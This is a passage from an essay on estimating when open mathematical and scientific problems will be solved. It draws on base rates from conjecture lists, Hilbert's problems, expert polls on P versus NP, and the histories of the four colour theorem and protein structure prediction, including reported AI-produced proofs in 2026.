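The conjecture concerns Boolean functions, which take a string of 0s and 1s and return a single 0 or 1. Karthikeyan, Sinha and Patil (2019), in *On the resolution of the sensitivity conjecture*, compare such a function to a row of switches wired to one light bulb. For any setting of the switches, you can count how many would change the bulb if flipped alone. The function's sensitivity is the highest count across all settings. Computer scientists had many other measures of a function's complexity and had proved that each is at most a fixed power of any other. Noam Nisan and Mario Szegedy conjectured that sensitivity is related to these measures in the same way.

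In 1992 Craig Gotsman and Nati Linial showed that the conjecture would follow from a statement about cubes. The statement is that if more than half the corners of an n-dimensional cube are coloured red, some red corner must have many red neighbours. The best result before 2019 guaranteed a number that grew only with the logarithm of n. *Induced subgraphs of hypercubes and a proof of the Sensitivity Conjecture* (Huang, 2019) raised this to the square root of n, which was more than enough to prove the conjecture. On an ordinary cube with five red corners, for example, some red corner must have at least two red neighbours.

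Huang represents the cube as a matrix, a table with a row and a column for each corner. It has a 1 where an edge joins two corners and a 0 elsewhere. He changes some of the 1s to -1s so that half of the matrix's eigenvalues, numbers that describe how it acts, equal √n and the other half equal -√n. He then deletes the rows and columns for the corners that are not red. Because these are fewer than half, Cauchy's interlace theorem, a standard result, guarantees that the largest remaining eigenvalue is at least √n. That eigenvalue can't exceed the largest number of red neighbours of any red corner, which completes the proof.

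The proof of the Sensitivity Conjecture takes about a page and a half. In *Sensitivity Conjecture resolved*, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson wrote that many of the best people in the field had spent months on the problem, and that the basic ingredients were all available in the early 1990s. The interlace theorem, which the proof uses, is about 200 years old, according to Quanta Magazine's *Decades-Old Computer Science Conjecture Solved in Two Pages* (2019).

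Experts have explained the delay differently. *Tools and Sensitivity* (2019), a post on a blog about computational complexity, attributes it to the minus signs, which might have occurred more readily to someone familiar with quantum computing. The mathematician Avi Wigderson says in the Institute for Advanced Study's *Former IAS Scholar Resolves Sensitivity Conjecture in Simple Concise Proof* that the problem eluded people partly because it had so many formulations, each suggesting other approaches. His explanation fits a low v, because if only a few of many plausible approaches are valid, people can spend decades on the others even though the right one is short.

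In a comment on Aaronson's post, Huang explained that he heard about the problem in November 2012 and tried every combinatorial technique he knew within a few weeks. In 2013 he began to think that eigenvalues were the right approach. He went back to the conjecture each time he learned a new tool, without success, until late 2018, when he began to think that interlacing might help. He thought of the sign change in June 2019, while writing a grant proposal in a Madrid hotel. He usually returned to the problem because of something he had learned elsewhere, which Wu's model leaves out.

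The conjecture had also received less work than its reputation suggests. Aaronson guessed that the community's combined search came to "years or decades". If the total was 20 researcher-years, the next 20 would have had a 40% chance of success under the gamma model with a = 1 and b = 10, and 6% under the log-uniform model with M = 1,000,000. Either figure would have justified another attempt. But the case doesn't show how often such attempts succeed, because it is famous for its short proof, and similar conjectures that are still open attract less attention.

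### Testing the claim that a tool is missing

An optimist can explain away any record of failure by saying that the right tool did not exist yet. They can say this after 5,000 researcher-years of failure and again after the next 5,000. Because the claim is compatible with any amount of failure, it gives no reason to expect success.

Knowing the solution doesn't settle whether a problem needed a new tool either, because "tool" is a loose word. *Mathematician to present a proof of the Sensitivity Conjecture* (2019) quotes Huang as saying that he had "finally identified the right tool". But he told The Emory Wheel, a student newspaper, that all the tools he used had existed for perhaps 20 to 30 years and that the difficulty was putting them together. If the sign change in his proof counts as a tool, every open problem lacks a tool, since some step of its solution is always missing. The word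 is useful only for something that people can describe without knowing the solution and can apply to other problems.

With that restriction, one can check the claim against solved problems by finding out when each ingredient of the solution became available. Wiles's route to Fermat's Last Theorem depended on a link that nobody had proved before 1986, so earlier mathematicians could not have completed it. The claim fails for the sensitivity conjecture, because somebody could have written Huang's proof in 1992.

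People who say that the tool for solving an open problem is missing should name it, or at least describe the obstacle it would have to overcome. Their claim is strongest when someone has proved that existing methods cannot work. Complexity theorists have proved that several families of methods, which people had hoped would work, cannot settle whether P equals NP, the question of whether every problem whose solutions are easy to check is also easy to solve. Without such a proof, the claim still implies a prediction about related problems. If the same obstacle blocks five of them, some should be solved soon after the tool is found, even if the most famous one is not.

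People should also say in advance how much failure with the tool would change their minds. In the example above, someone who still gave the tool a 20% chance of transforming B after 100 unsuccessful researcher-years would need a specific reason to think those attempts did not test it properly.

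## Taking base rates from comparable problems

An estimate that has gone through all the earlier steps can still be wrong because it started from a bad prior. Comparing it with the base rate for a reference class (a set of similar past problems) is therefore a useful check.

### Choosing a reference class

A useful class of problems resembles the open problem in the things that affect its chances of being solved, such as the field, the form of the question and the effort already spent. Famous conjectures are a reasonable class for problem B, which has had 5,000 researcher-years of work, but not for problem A, which has had five. Problem A belongs with questions that somebody raised in a paper or two and hardly anyone followed up. Narrowing a class makes its members more alike but leaves fewer of them, and with only ten cases, one or two lucky solutions can double the rate.

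The class must also include problems that nobody has solved. In *Scientific and technological knowledge grows linearly over time* (2024), Kang, Fu and colleagues collected 61 conjectures proved since 1960 and found no significant change over the decades in how long the proofs took. The median wait was about 30 years. That figure is a poor guide to how long an open conjecture will last, because the list leaves out every conjecture that remains unproved.

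Base rates taken from famous problems can also overstate how long problems take to solve. A conjecture that stays open for a century often becomes famous, partly for that reason, so a sample of famous problems leaves out most of those proved within two years.

A list of problems compiled before anyone knew the answers avoids both faults, because it includes those that were solved quickly as well as those that remain unsolved. It still reflects the compiler's taste, and a famous compiler can attract people to problems they would otherwise have ignored.

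### How long conjectures have lasted

Researchers at AI Impacts, a group that studies the future of AI, gathered conjectures from Wikipedia in 2014 and updated the list in 2020. Bergal (2020), in *Resolutions of mathematical conjectures over time*, reports that they used a Kaplan–Meier estimator, which draws on open conjectures as well as resolved ones. For each age at which a conjecture was resolved, the method takes the conjectures still open just before that age and calculates what share stayed open. Multiplying these shares up to any given age gives the fraction of conjectures still open at that age. A conjecture that is open today counts only up to its present age.

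An exponential curve with a half-life of 117 years fits the result closely, and Bergal's summary rounds this to about 100. She warns that people may be more likely to remember old conjectures that were solved, which would make the half-life look too short. Especially hard conjectures may also be better known, which would make the half-life look too long.

In *On the distribution of time-to-proof of mathematical conjectures*, Hisano and Sornette (2012) found usable dates for 144 of the conjectures on Wikipedia's list. Mathematicians had settled 60 of these by January 2012. The simplest model that fitted was a constant 1% chance of a solution each year. But three other distributions fitted about as well, and Hisano and Sornette conclude that the data are too sparse to choose between them.

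Hisano and Sornette mainly warn that growth in the number of mathematicians hides the true pattern of waiting times. The number of conjectures on the list grew by about 2% a year, close to the growth rate of the world's population, which they use as a rough stand-in for the number of mathematicians. At that rate, half of all conjectures ever posed date from the last 35 years, so none of those can have waited longer than that. Long waits will therefore be rare in the record even if a typical conjecture needs centuries. They also suspect that the list omits many conjectures settled within a few decades.

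The two studies give different rates. A half-life of 100 years means a 0.7% chance of a solution each year, and the fitted 117 years means 0.6%. A 1% chance each year means a half-life of 69 years. An open conjecture has a 26% chance of being solved in the next 50 years under the 117-year half-life, and a 39% chance under the 1% rate.

Such a rate is easy to misuse. In 2010 New Scientist used the waiting times of 18 solved problems to put the chance that somebody would settle P versus NP by 2024 at about 50%. Hisano and Sornette put it at 41%, which is what a steady 1% a year gives for the whole 53 years from 1971, when Stephen Cook posed the problem. But by 2012, the first 41 of those years had already passed without a solution, and the same rate gives only an 11% chance for the remaining 12.

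In 2026 AI systems proved a series of famous conjectures, including the 167-year-old Riemann hypothesis. Results like these barely change a long-run average. At 1% a year, 60 solutions correspond to about 6,000 combined years of waiting across all the conjectures. Suppose, for illustration, that nobody solved any of the other 84 until 2026 and that AI systems then solved 20 of them. The average rate would rise only to 1.1%, although the rate in 2026 itself would be 24%. The AI Impacts curve would also mislead, because it would drop at the age each conjecture had reached in 2026, wrongly suggesting that conjectures are especially likely to be solved at those ages. Both studies therefore describe how fast people solved conjectures without such systems, and neither is a good guide to 2027.

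### How a steady rate can hide falling returns

A constant yearly rate need not mean that each researcher-year is as likely to succeed as the one before, because the number of researcher-years in each calendar year has been growing.

Under the log-uniform prior, the chance of a solution per researcher-year is 1/(E·ln(M/E)), where E is the effort so far and M is the maximum difficulty. If total effort grows by a fraction g each year, the coming year adds gE researcher-years. Multiplying the two gives the yearly rate:

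g / ln(M/E)

With g = 3% and M = 20E, the rate is 0.03/3.0, or about 1% a year. After 23 years, total effort has doubled, so M is only 10 times E. The yearly rate has risen to 1.3%, while the chance of success per researcher-year has fallen by about a third. If M is a much larger multiple of E, the yearly rate is lower and changes even less.

So the 1% that Hisano and Sornette found is compatible with steeply falling returns to effort. It would also fit a constant number of researchers whose work never became less productive. We can't tell the two apart from the dates, and the difference matters as soon as the growth of effort changes. If AI systems did as much work on a problem in one year as everybody had done before, the chance of a solution that year would be ln(2)/ln(20), or 23%. If people stopped working on it, the chance would be zero.

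### Hilbert's 23 problems

Hilbert's 1900 list of 23 problems, all open at the time, is the best-known list of its kind, but counting the solutions is difficult. The fourth and twenty-third problems are too vague for anyone to say what would solve them, which leaves 21. The strict count below includes a problem only if mathematicians now agree that every part of it is solved. The generous count adds problems with a disputed solution.

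| By the end of | Strict count | Generous count |
|---|---|---|
| 1950 | 4 of 21 | 6 of 21 |
| 2000 | 9 of 21 | 13 of 21 |
| 2026 | 9 of 21 | 15 of 21 |

The first problem, whether any set is larger than the set of whole numbers but smaller than the set of real numbers, shows why the counts differ. Kurt Gödel and Paul Cohen showed that the usual axioms of mathematics can neither prove nor disprove that such a set exists, and mathematicians disagree about whether that is an answer. The fifth has an accepted solution under one reading but remains open under another. Even an agreed solution can later be called into question. Josip Plemelj answered the twenty-first problem in 1908, but in 1989 Andrei Bolibrukh showed that the answer to a stricter version is no.

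The Riemann hypothesis does not change either count, because Hilbert's eighth problem also includes Goldbach's conjecture and the twin prime conjecture, which are both still open.

Over the century to 2000, the strict count implies a rate of about 0.6% a year and the generous one about 1%. Those are nearly the same as the rates from AI Impacts and from Hisano and Sornette. The agreement is encouraging, though with 21 problems it could partly be luck. It also means that the definition of a solution can change the estimated rate as much as the choice between the two studies does.

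Effort on Hilbert's problems varied widely. Max Dehn solved the third in 1900, the year Hilbert posed it, so it can't have taken more than a few researcher-years. The tenth took until 1970, when Yuri Matiyasevich completed work by Martin Davis, Hilary Putnam and Julia Robinson. Number theorists worked on the Riemann hypothesis throughout the twentieth century. Hilbert's list also made its problems famous, which led people to work on them. A base rate taken from the list therefore suits problems that a leading figure has promoted, and is probably too high for similar problems that nobody promoted.

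### Did Hilbert rank three problems in the wrong order?

According to a well-known story, Hilbert told an audience in about 1920 that he hoped to live to see a proof of the Riemann hypothesis. He said the youngest people present might live to see a proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, but nobody in the hall would live to see a proof that 2^√2 is transcendental, meaning it is not a root of any nonzero polynomial with whole-number coefficients.

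The story appears in Constance Reid's 1970 biography of Hilbert and comes from Carl Ludwig Siegel, who heard the lecture as a student. It relies on one person's memory of a lecture decades earlier, so the wording may not be right. The remark about 2^√2 fits what Hilbert had published. His seventh problem covers that number, and in 1900 he called the proof very difficult and expected it to need entirely new methods. His optimism about the Riemann hypothesis is harder to reconcile with another famous remark, which Aaronson (2026) quotes in *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis*. Hilbert said that if he woke after sleeping for a thousand years, he would first ask whether anyone had proved it.

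If Siegel remembered correctly, the order so far has been the opposite of what Hilbert predicted. Rodion Kuzmin proved that 2^√2 is transcendental in 1930, building on an idea of Aleksandr Gelfond's. Wiles completed his proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 1994, when a listener who had been 18 in 1920 would have been 92. The Riemann hypothesis remains unproven, and Hilbert died in 1943.

The dates show that Hilbert's forecasts were poor, but not that he misjudged how much work each problem needed. In Siegel's account, Hilbert was hopeful about the Riemann hypothesis because of recent progress on it, but partial progress can stop well short of a proof. The problem of 2^√2 had probably received much less work, so the fact that it was still open in 1920 was only weak evidence that it was hard. The story is famous because the forecast failed so completely, so it is not a good basis for estimating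 how often experts get such rankings wrong.

### Two later lists

In 1979 the computer scientists Michael Garey and David Johnson ended their book *Computers and Intractability* with a list of 12 open problems. Each concerned a computing task, such as testing whether a number is prime. The question was whether the task has a fast algorithm or is NP-complete, meaning that a fast algorithm for it would give fast algorithms for thousands of other tasks. Because the questions were precise, it is much easier to tell which ones people have answered.

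Researchers had settled six of the 12 problems by the end of 1982 and another four by 2006, including the one about primes, for which they found a fast algorithm. The other two, on comparing networks and on scheduling jobs across three processors, were still open at the end of 2025. On average, researchers settled about 17% of the remaining problems per year in the first four years, under 5% in the next 24 and none in the 19 after that.

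This looks much more like a mixture of easy and hard problems than a constant rate of solution. The theory of NP-completeness was only eight years old in 1979, so the list probably contained several easy questions that few people had tried. The evidence is only suggestive, because the list had just 12 problems. But a base rate from old conjectures would clearly have been far too low for a new question in a new field.

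The Clay Mathematics Institute chose its seven Millennium Prize problems in 2000 partly because they had gone unsolved for so long. By the end of 2025 mathematicians had solved one, the Poincaré conjecture, a rate of about 0.6% per problem per year. Two more were solved in 2026. Computational Complexity's *Navier-Stokes and Lean* (2026) records that OpenAI announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, about the equations of fluid flow, in September. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis followed in November. The earlier rate had matched the older studies for 25 years, but it was useless for predicting what happened in 2026.

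### Davidson's forecast of human-level AI

Some problems have no list of comparable problems from which to take a base rate. In his 2021 forecast of human-level AI, Davidson treated the field's history as a series of failed trials, and his result depends most on the chance of success in the first one. He estimated that chance from broad reference classes, including ambitious but feasible technologies that a serious scientific field is explicitly trying to build, and developments that transform work and society. He judged that the chance in the first calendar year should be between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100, and chose 1 in 300 as his central value. The AI Impacts half-life for conjectures corresponds to about 1 in 170 a year, also within that range.

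Davidson estimated the chance of human-level AI by 2036 using three definitions of a trial. Defining trials by calendar years gave 4%, defining them by researcher-years gave 8%, and defining them by fixed percentage increases in the computing power used for the largest AI systems gave 15%. He then averaged the three, with a 10% initial weight on the possibility that human-level AI is impossible, and reached 8% by 2036 and 20% by 2100. Other inputs he found plausible gave results from 1% to 18% by 2036.

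A commenter on *Grokking “Semi-informative priors over AI timelines”*, a 2022 explanation of Davidson's model, objected that the idea of a "first trial" in AI research makes no sense, and that a probability attached to it is useless. Davidson had already argued that nobody needs to believe in the trials, because the model amounts to a prior over the total time, work or computing power that success requires. That answers the objection about trials but doesn't settle where the prior should come from, and Davidson called his own choice of reference classes highly subjective.

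AI has since advanced much faster than one would expect from these figures. If 2021 to 2026 count as six more failures, the calendar-year version gives a 2.6% chance by 2036. Yet the AI systems of 2026, a year counted as a failure, proved the Riemann hypothesis, and Aaronson wrote that month that many of the smartest people he knows expect AI to start improving itself within 12 to 18 months. The model treats a failure in 2026 the same as one in 1966. Davidson deliberately excluded evidence of such differences and offered the result as a starting point that other evidence could change, but by 2026 that evidence was so strong that the starting point hardly mattered.

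### Forecasts about P versus NP

Experts are another source of base rates, because some have made the same forecast repeatedly. The computer scientist William Gasarch has polled researchers three times about P versus NP. His *The P=?NP Poll* (2002) reports the first poll, and his *SIGACT News Complexity Theory Column 100* compares all three.

| Poll | Respondents | Expected an answer before 2100 | Thought P ≠ NP | Thought P ≠ NP, among those who chose a side |
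|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2002 | 100 | 62% | 61% | 87% |
| 2012 | 152 | 53% | 83% | 91% |
| 2019 | 124 | 66% | 88% | 88% |

Among people who chose a side, the share who thought P and NP differ barely changed between 2002 and 2019, as shown in the last column, which is calculated from Gasarch's figures. The share of all respondents who thought so rose from 61% to 88%, but 22 people gave no opinion in 2002, compared with none in 2019, when Gasarch used an online form that discouraged unusual answers. Lipton (2024), in *Guess Which Way?*, takes the rise as growing confidence that P and NP differ, and adds that 99% of the experts in the 2019 poll thought they did.

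Of the 79 people who answered the question about timing in 2002, 17 (22%) expected a solution by 2019. They were wrong, but 22% is not far from the 16% that a base rate of 1% a year gives for those 18 years. Individual forecasts varied widely. Juris Hartmanis, a founder of the field, expected a solution by 2012, and László Lovász named 2017. Lance Fortnow, who writes the blog Computational Complexity with Gasarch, named 2050 but said that the solution might come in 5 years or 500. By 2019 Fortnow was saying that he would always answer "50 years in the future", which is a constant-rate model, in which the expected wait never gets shorter.

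Gasarch has also published his own forecasts for the Unique Games Conjecture, which concerns how well fast algorithms can approximate the best answer to certain problems. In Computational Complexity's *AI, Math, the document-drop. Non-Tech Thoughts* (2026), he recalls that in 2006 he expected a proof by 2011, and in 2016 he expected one by 2026. In January 2026 he thought it would take another 10 to 20 years. OpenAI released a proof in October 2026 (Aaronson, *The Mathocalypse*, 2026). Gasarch's 2016 forecast came true, but only because of a development he did not foresee even in January 2026.

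By late 2026 two leading complexity theorists had drawn opposite conclusions about P versus NP from the same run of AI results. Aaronson (2026), in *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen*, discusses proofs by Anthropic and OpenAI of VP ≠ VNP, an algebraic version of P ≠ NP. He raised his confidence that P ≠ NP from 95% to 96%, but would not guess when a proof might come. The next day, in *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT* (2026), he wrote that he now feels a proof "is not far". OpenAI had just found the exact exponent that governs how fast computers can multiply large matrices, which required showing that no faster method exists. Aaronson had never expected such a proof to be much easier than proving P ≠ NP.

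Fortnow disagrees, writing in Computational Complexity's *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (2026) that he does not expect to see a proof of P ≠ NP in his lifetime "by man or machine". Such a proof must show that every efficient algorithm fails, including every possible setting of a neural network, and he thinks nobody has a good approach. He compares using language models on the problem to asking cavemen to work together to reach the moon. A reader replied that someone could once have said the same about the Kepler conjecture on packing spheres, whose proof had to rule out every possible arrangement. The reader added that AI may soon do the equivalent of centuries of research in months.

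Fortnow's forecast is lower than the old base rate implies. At 1% a year, the chance of a solution within 30 years is 26%, even without help from AI. He could justify a lower figure if P versus NP is much harder than most famous conjectures, and the lack of an approach is some evidence that it is. But experts' views about approaches have a mixed record here. In *My responses to GASARCH's P vs. NP poll*, written for the second poll, Aaronson called geometric complexity theory the only programme that even tried to deal with the biggest obstacle he knew of. That programme directly targeted a question that the VP ≠ VNP proofs answered in 2026, but the proofs did not use it.

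Aaronson has the better reference class. Complexity theorists had regarded VP versus VNP as a warm-up for P versus NP since the late 1970s, long before anyone knew the answer. Solving it also required ruling out every efficient method of a certain kind, which is the part of P versus NP that Fortnow thinks is out of reach. Still, one warm-up and a few related results are too little evidence to predict when P versus NP will be solved, and it could be far harder than any of them.

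If AI systems keep failing to solve an open problem, their failures will need to be interpreted as carefully as human ones. Gasarch asks whether ten years without an AI solution would show that known techniques are not enough. He thinks it probably would not, because AI systems may not have tried every combination of known ideas and AI companies may have stopped trying.

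## Applying the method to the four colour theorem and protein structure prediction

We can try the method on two solved problems with well-documented histories. The four colour problem is whether four colours are always enough to colour a map so that no two neighbouring countries match. Protein structure prediction is the problem of working out a protein's shape from the sequence of amino acids in its chain. Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved in 1976 that four colours are enough, and AlphaFold, an AI system from DeepMind, largely solved protein structure prediction in 2020. For each problem, we consider what an observer should have concluded at various dates before the solution.

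Nobody counted the researcher-years spent on either problem, so the effort figures below are estimates that could easily be off by a factor of three in either direction.

### Kempe's false proof

In October 1852 Francis Guthrie was colouring the counties on a map of England when he noticed that he needed only four colours, and he asked whether four would be enough for every map. According to Wilson's *Wolfgang Haken and the Four-Color Problem*, nobody made progress until 1878, when Arthur Cayley raised the question at a meeting of the London Mathematical Society. The next year Alfred Kempe, a barrister who had studied under Cayley, published a proof.

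Kempe considered the smallest map that needs five colours, known as a minimal counterexample, and tried to show that it cannot exist. He proved that every map contains a country with at most five neighbours. If a country has three neighbours or fewer, you can remove it, use four colours for the smaller map that remains, and put the country back in a colour that its neighbours don't use.

A country with four neighbours is harder, because the neighbours may use all four colours. Suppose they are red, blue, green and yellow, in that order around the country. Start from the red neighbour and mark every country you can reach by passing only through red and green ones. If this chain doesn't reach the green neighbour, swap red and green throughout it, which leaves red free for the country in the middle. If it does, it cuts the blue neighbour off from the yellow one, so you can swap blue and yellow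 in the chain that starts at the blue neighbour, which leaves blue free.

For a country with five neighbours, Kempe made two swaps at once. In 1890 Percy Heawood showed that the two swaps can interfere with each other, so the proof fails. He used the part of the argument that still worked to prove that five colours are always enough.

The mistake had stood for 11 years, and Wilson's history mentions no work on the problem in between. Few people look for a proof that they think somebody already has, so those years should count as almost no effort, even though they add to the problem's age. Anyone who compiled base rates in 1885 would also have listed the problem as solved in 27 years. One head of a mathematics department thought that Appel and Haken's correct proof had a similar effect. He refused to let them meet his graduate students because, he said, no first-rate mathematician would now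 look for a better proof.

In 1890 the four colour problem looked much like problem A. De Morgan, Cayley, Kempe, Heawood and a few others had spent perhaps 5 researcher-years on it, and only one case remained. As with A, another 50 researcher-years would have had a 77% chance of success under the gamma model (a = 1, b = 10) and a 20% chance under the log-uniform model (M = 1,000,000). The solution probably took more than 150 researcher-years, because the remaining case contained nearly all the difficulty.

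### Reducible configurations and discharging

Heawood's objection left Kempe's plan intact. Mathematicians could replace the troublesome case, a country with five neighbours, with a list of larger arrangements of countries, called configurations. The list has to be unavoidable, meaning every map contains at least one of its configurations. Each configuration also has to be reducible, meaning it cannot occur in a minimal counterexample. A list with both properties proves the theorem, because a minimal counterexample would have to contain one of the configurations, and none of them can occur in it.

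To prove that a configuration is reducible, you remove it, colour the rest of the map, and show that every colouring of the surrounding ring of countries extends to the countries inside, either directly or after some of Kempe's swaps. In 1913 George Birkhoff did this for a diamond of four countries with five neighbours each. Its ring has six countries and 31 essentially different colourings, of which 16 extend directly and the other 15 after swaps. The number of colourings roughly triples with each country added to the ring, reaching 22,144 for a ring of 12 and 199,291 for a ring of 14.

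Heinrich Heesch invented discharging, a method for proving that a list is unavoidable. Call a country with five neighbours a pentagon, one with six a hexagon, and so on. In 1904, Paul Wernicke proved that if every country on a map has at least five neighbours, the map contains either two adjacent pentagons or a pentagon next to a hexagon. This simple example can be proved by discharging as follows.

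1. Give each country with k neighbours a charge of 6 - k, so that a pentagon has 1, a hexagon 0 and a heptagon -1. A formula of Euler's implies that the charges on the whole map add up to 12.
2. Suppose that the map contains neither of Wernicke's arrangements. Every neighbour of a pentagon then has at least seven sides.
3. Move a fifth of a unit of charge from each pentagon to each of its five neighbours. Every pentagon now has a charge of 0.
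4. A heptagon needs six pentagons around it to end up with a positive charge, but two of the six would then be adjacent, which the second step rules out. An octagon starts at -2 and can gain at most 8/5, so it stays negative, as do larger countries.
5. No country now has a positive charge, yet the total is still 12. This is impossible, so the map must contain one of the two arrangements.

Wernicke's list does not prove the four colour theorem, because his two configurations aren't reducible. The hard part is finding rules for moving charge that produce a list containing only reducible configurations.

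### The record in 1950 and 1970

If an average of 15 mathematicians gave the problem a tenth of their time from 1890 to 1950, they added 90 researcher-years and brought the total to about 100. Amateurs put in many more hours, but Appel and Haken say in a 1977 account of their work that many amateurs rediscovered De Morgan's proof that five countries cannot all border one another and mistook it for a proof of the theorem. Together, those attempts should count as little more than one.

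One measure of progress on the four colour theorem was the proven minimum number of countries in a counterexample, which kept rising. Philip Franklin showed in 1922 that a counterexample needed at least 26 countries by Wilson's account, or 22 by Appel and Haken's. By 1950 the minimum was 36, and in 1968 Øystein Ore and Joel Stemple raised it to 41, in a proof with so many special cases that they left the full details in a library at Yale. This figure was a poor guide to how much work remained, because a proof has to cover maps of every size, and raising the minimum to 41 still left infinitely many sizes.

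An observer in 1950 would have learned more by counting approaches. Several people had collected reducible configurations and a few had built unavoidable lists, but hardly anyone had tried to do both together, as Heesch was proposing. He estimated that the list would contain about 10,000 configurations. Haken, who heard him lecture at Kiel in 1948, remembered him mentioning that 500 had been checked, at about one a day. At that pace the rest would take nearly 40 years of working days, and larger configurations would take much longer. Based on the effort alone, another 50 researcher-years had a 31% chance of success under the gamma model and 4% under the log-uniform one. An observer using the method would have put the chance of a proof by hand near the lower figure, and would have had reason to look again once machines could do the checking.

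By 1965, Karl Dürre, a schoolteacher working with Heesch, had written a program that tested configurations for D-reducibility, the simplest kind of reducibility. A configuration with a ring of 12 took about six hours on the computer in Hanover, and some with a ring of 13 took up to 61 hours. Heesch and Dürre estimated that all 10,000 configurations might take 50,000 hours. If computers doubled in speed every two years, that would fall to about 1,100 hours by 1976.

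The prospects looked worse in 1970, when a new discharging experiment of Heesch's produced 8,900 configurations, some with rings of 18 countries. Each extra country in the ring quadrupled the computing time. Appel and Haken calculated that checking a thousand configurations with rings of 18 would take more than 11 years on a fast computer, and no such computer had enough storage.

By then the total effort was perhaps 150 researcher-years. Six more years at a somewhat faster pace would add about 20, giving an 11% chance of success under the gamma model and 1.4% under the log-uniform model. If an observer thought there was a 30% chance that computers had made the old record irrelevant, the gamma figure would rise to 28%. So by this method, a proof by 1976 would have looked unlikely but well worth attempting.

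Experts were more pessimistic. Bill Tutte, a leading figure in the field, wrote in 1974 that people who used this approach were real optimists. Experts had also recently seen it fail in public. In September 1971 Yoshio Shimamoto, who ran a computer centre on Long Island, found that the theorem would follow if one particular configuration with a ring of 14 was D-reducible. Rumours of a proof spread round the world until a 26-hour computer run showed that the configuration was not D-reducible.

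### The 1976 proof

Haken thought everyone else was working on the wrong half of the problem. Others gathered reducible configurations by the hundred and hoped to assemble them into an unavoidable list. He and Appel spent nine-tenths of their time on the list and tested its configurations for reducibility only near the end. "The weakest point is always the one you should improve," Haken said later. To avoid wasting time on hopeless configurations, they left out any that had one of three features Heesch had never seen in a reducible one.

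Appel and Haken began in late 1972 with a program that redistributed charge and printed the resulting unavoidable configurations. At first they revised it every couple of weeks. By late 1974 they had proved that their procedure would produce a finite list, and a trial on maps without adjacent pentagons needed only 47 configurations. They guessed that the full problem would be 50 times as unwieldy, a slight underestimate, and carried on.

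Appel and Haken finished in June 1976 with a proof that used 487 rules for moving charge. They had analysed some 10,000 neighbourhoods by hand and used 1,200 hours on three computers, close to what the 1965 projection gives. The match is partly luck, because they needed fewer and smaller configurations than Heesch had expected. The published list has 1,482 configurations, none with a ring larger than 14.

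They estimated that checking one of the more difficult configurations by hand would take one person about five years. If even 200 of the 1,482 were that hard, checking those alone would take 1,000 researcher-years, several times as much work as mathematicians had done on the problem since 1852. The difficulty, at least by this route, was therefore perhaps 170 researcher-years with computers and far more without them.

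Other people were close behind. Frank Allaire at the University of Waterloo had better methods for testing reducibility and expected to finish within months, and colleagues expected Walter Stromquist, a doctoral student at Harvard, to finish within a year. No one knew how close the others were, but an observer who had questioned each group separately in 1975 could have found out. When several groups are nearing a solution at the same time with the same method, the method and the machines have probably made the problem tractable, and solving it no longer depends on one person's insight.

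Later work supports the idea that computers were the missing tool. In 1994 Neil Robertson and three colleagues cut the list to 633 configurations and the rules to 32, and used a computer for both halves of the proof. In 2004 Georges Gonthier used the proof checker Coq to verify a formal version. John Steinberger's *An Unavoidable Set of D-Reducible Configurations* (2009) uses only the simplest kind of reducibility but needs 2,822 configurations. In *The Four Color Theorem with Linearly Many Reducible Configurations* (2026), Inoue, Kawarabayashi and colleagues use more than 8,200 configurations to get a faster way of colouring maps. They note that every correct proof so far has relied on a computer.

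Edward Moore constructed a map whose smallest reducible configuration has a ring of 12. Any proof that relies on reducible configurations must therefore handle a ring with at least 22,144 colourings, which is an obstacle to doing it by hand. A short proof of another type may still exist.

### Protein structure prediction and its blind tests

A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a shape, and its shape largely determines what it does. Bouatta, Sorger and AlQuraishi (2021), in *Protein structure prediction by AlphaFold2*, trace the problem to an experiment Christian Anfinsen published in 1961, which showed that the sequence of amino acids encodes the folded shape.

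People use "the protein folding problem" for several questions. Dill, Ozkan and colleagues (2007), in *The protein folding problem*, separate three of them: how the forces between atoms produce the final shape, how to compute that shape from the sequence, and how a real protein finds it so quickly among a vast number of possibilities. Only the second, structure prediction, is relevant here. Biologists can recognise a solution to it because they can compare a predicted shape with a measured one.

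Since 1994 researchers have tested their predictions every two years in the Critical Assessment of Structure Prediction (CASP). As *CASP16 Protein Monomer Structure Prediction Assessment* describes it, laboratories tell the organisers about structures they have worked out but not yet published. The organisers release the sequences, research groups submit predictions, and independent assessors compare them with the measured structures. Since no participant has seen the answers, a method cannot do well just because its designers tuned it to known cases.

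The main score, GDT_TS, runs from 0 to 100. Assessors lay the predicted structure over the measured one and calculate the percentage of amino acids within 1, 2, 4 and 8 ångströms of their measured positions (an ångström is a ten-billionth of a metre). The score is the average of the four percentages, so a prediction with 40%, 60%, 80% and 100% within those distances scores 70. *The breakthrough in protein structure prediction* puts the score of a largely random model at about 20. Predictions that score above 90 are roughly as close to the measured structure as the measurements allow.

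### The record in 2007 and 2018

CASP attracted 110 research groups in 2024. If about 100 groups with two full-time people each worked on prediction in a typical year from 1994, they put in 200 researcher-years annually. Adding 400 researcher-years for the decades before 1994 gives a total of about 3,000 by 2007 and 5,200 by the end of 2018.

Progress was slow in the early rounds. *Critical assessment of methods of protein structure prediction*, the organisers' report on the seventh round, calculates that the quality of typical mid-range models based on a known relative had about doubled since 1994. Predictions without a relative had gone from near-random to impressive for some small proteins. But the change from one round to the next was often modest, and it was hard to measure because each round used different proteins and, according to *Evaluation of template‐based modeling in CASP13*,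 the targets had become substantially larger.

An observer in 2007 could have seen two main approaches. One simulated the physics of the protein chain and had produced good structures for chains of 20 to 36 amino acids. Most proteins have hundreds, however, and *The breakthrough in protein structure prediction* reports that physical methods did not scale to larger targets. The other looked for a related protein whose structure biologists already knew. Related proteins keep much the same shape even when their sequences differ greatly, so each new measured structure helped to predict others. The Protein Data Bank, the public collection of these structures, grew from roughly 3,000 entries in 1994 to 45,000 in 2007 and 170,000 in 2020.

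Asked when the problem would be solved, Dill and colleagues answered that researchers had already solved the central problems of principle. Web servers could commonly predict the structures of small proteins to within 2 to 6 ångströms. They listed goals that remained, including predicting large proteins and proteins that sit in cell membranes, and keeping errors consistently below 3 ångströms. In 2008 *Science* ran an article on folding titled "Problem Solved* (*sort of)", according to UCSF's *Predicting protein shape*. This optimism was early by more than a decade, but it does not seem to have stopped work as Kempe's proof did. Every two years, new CASP scores showed how far there was to go.

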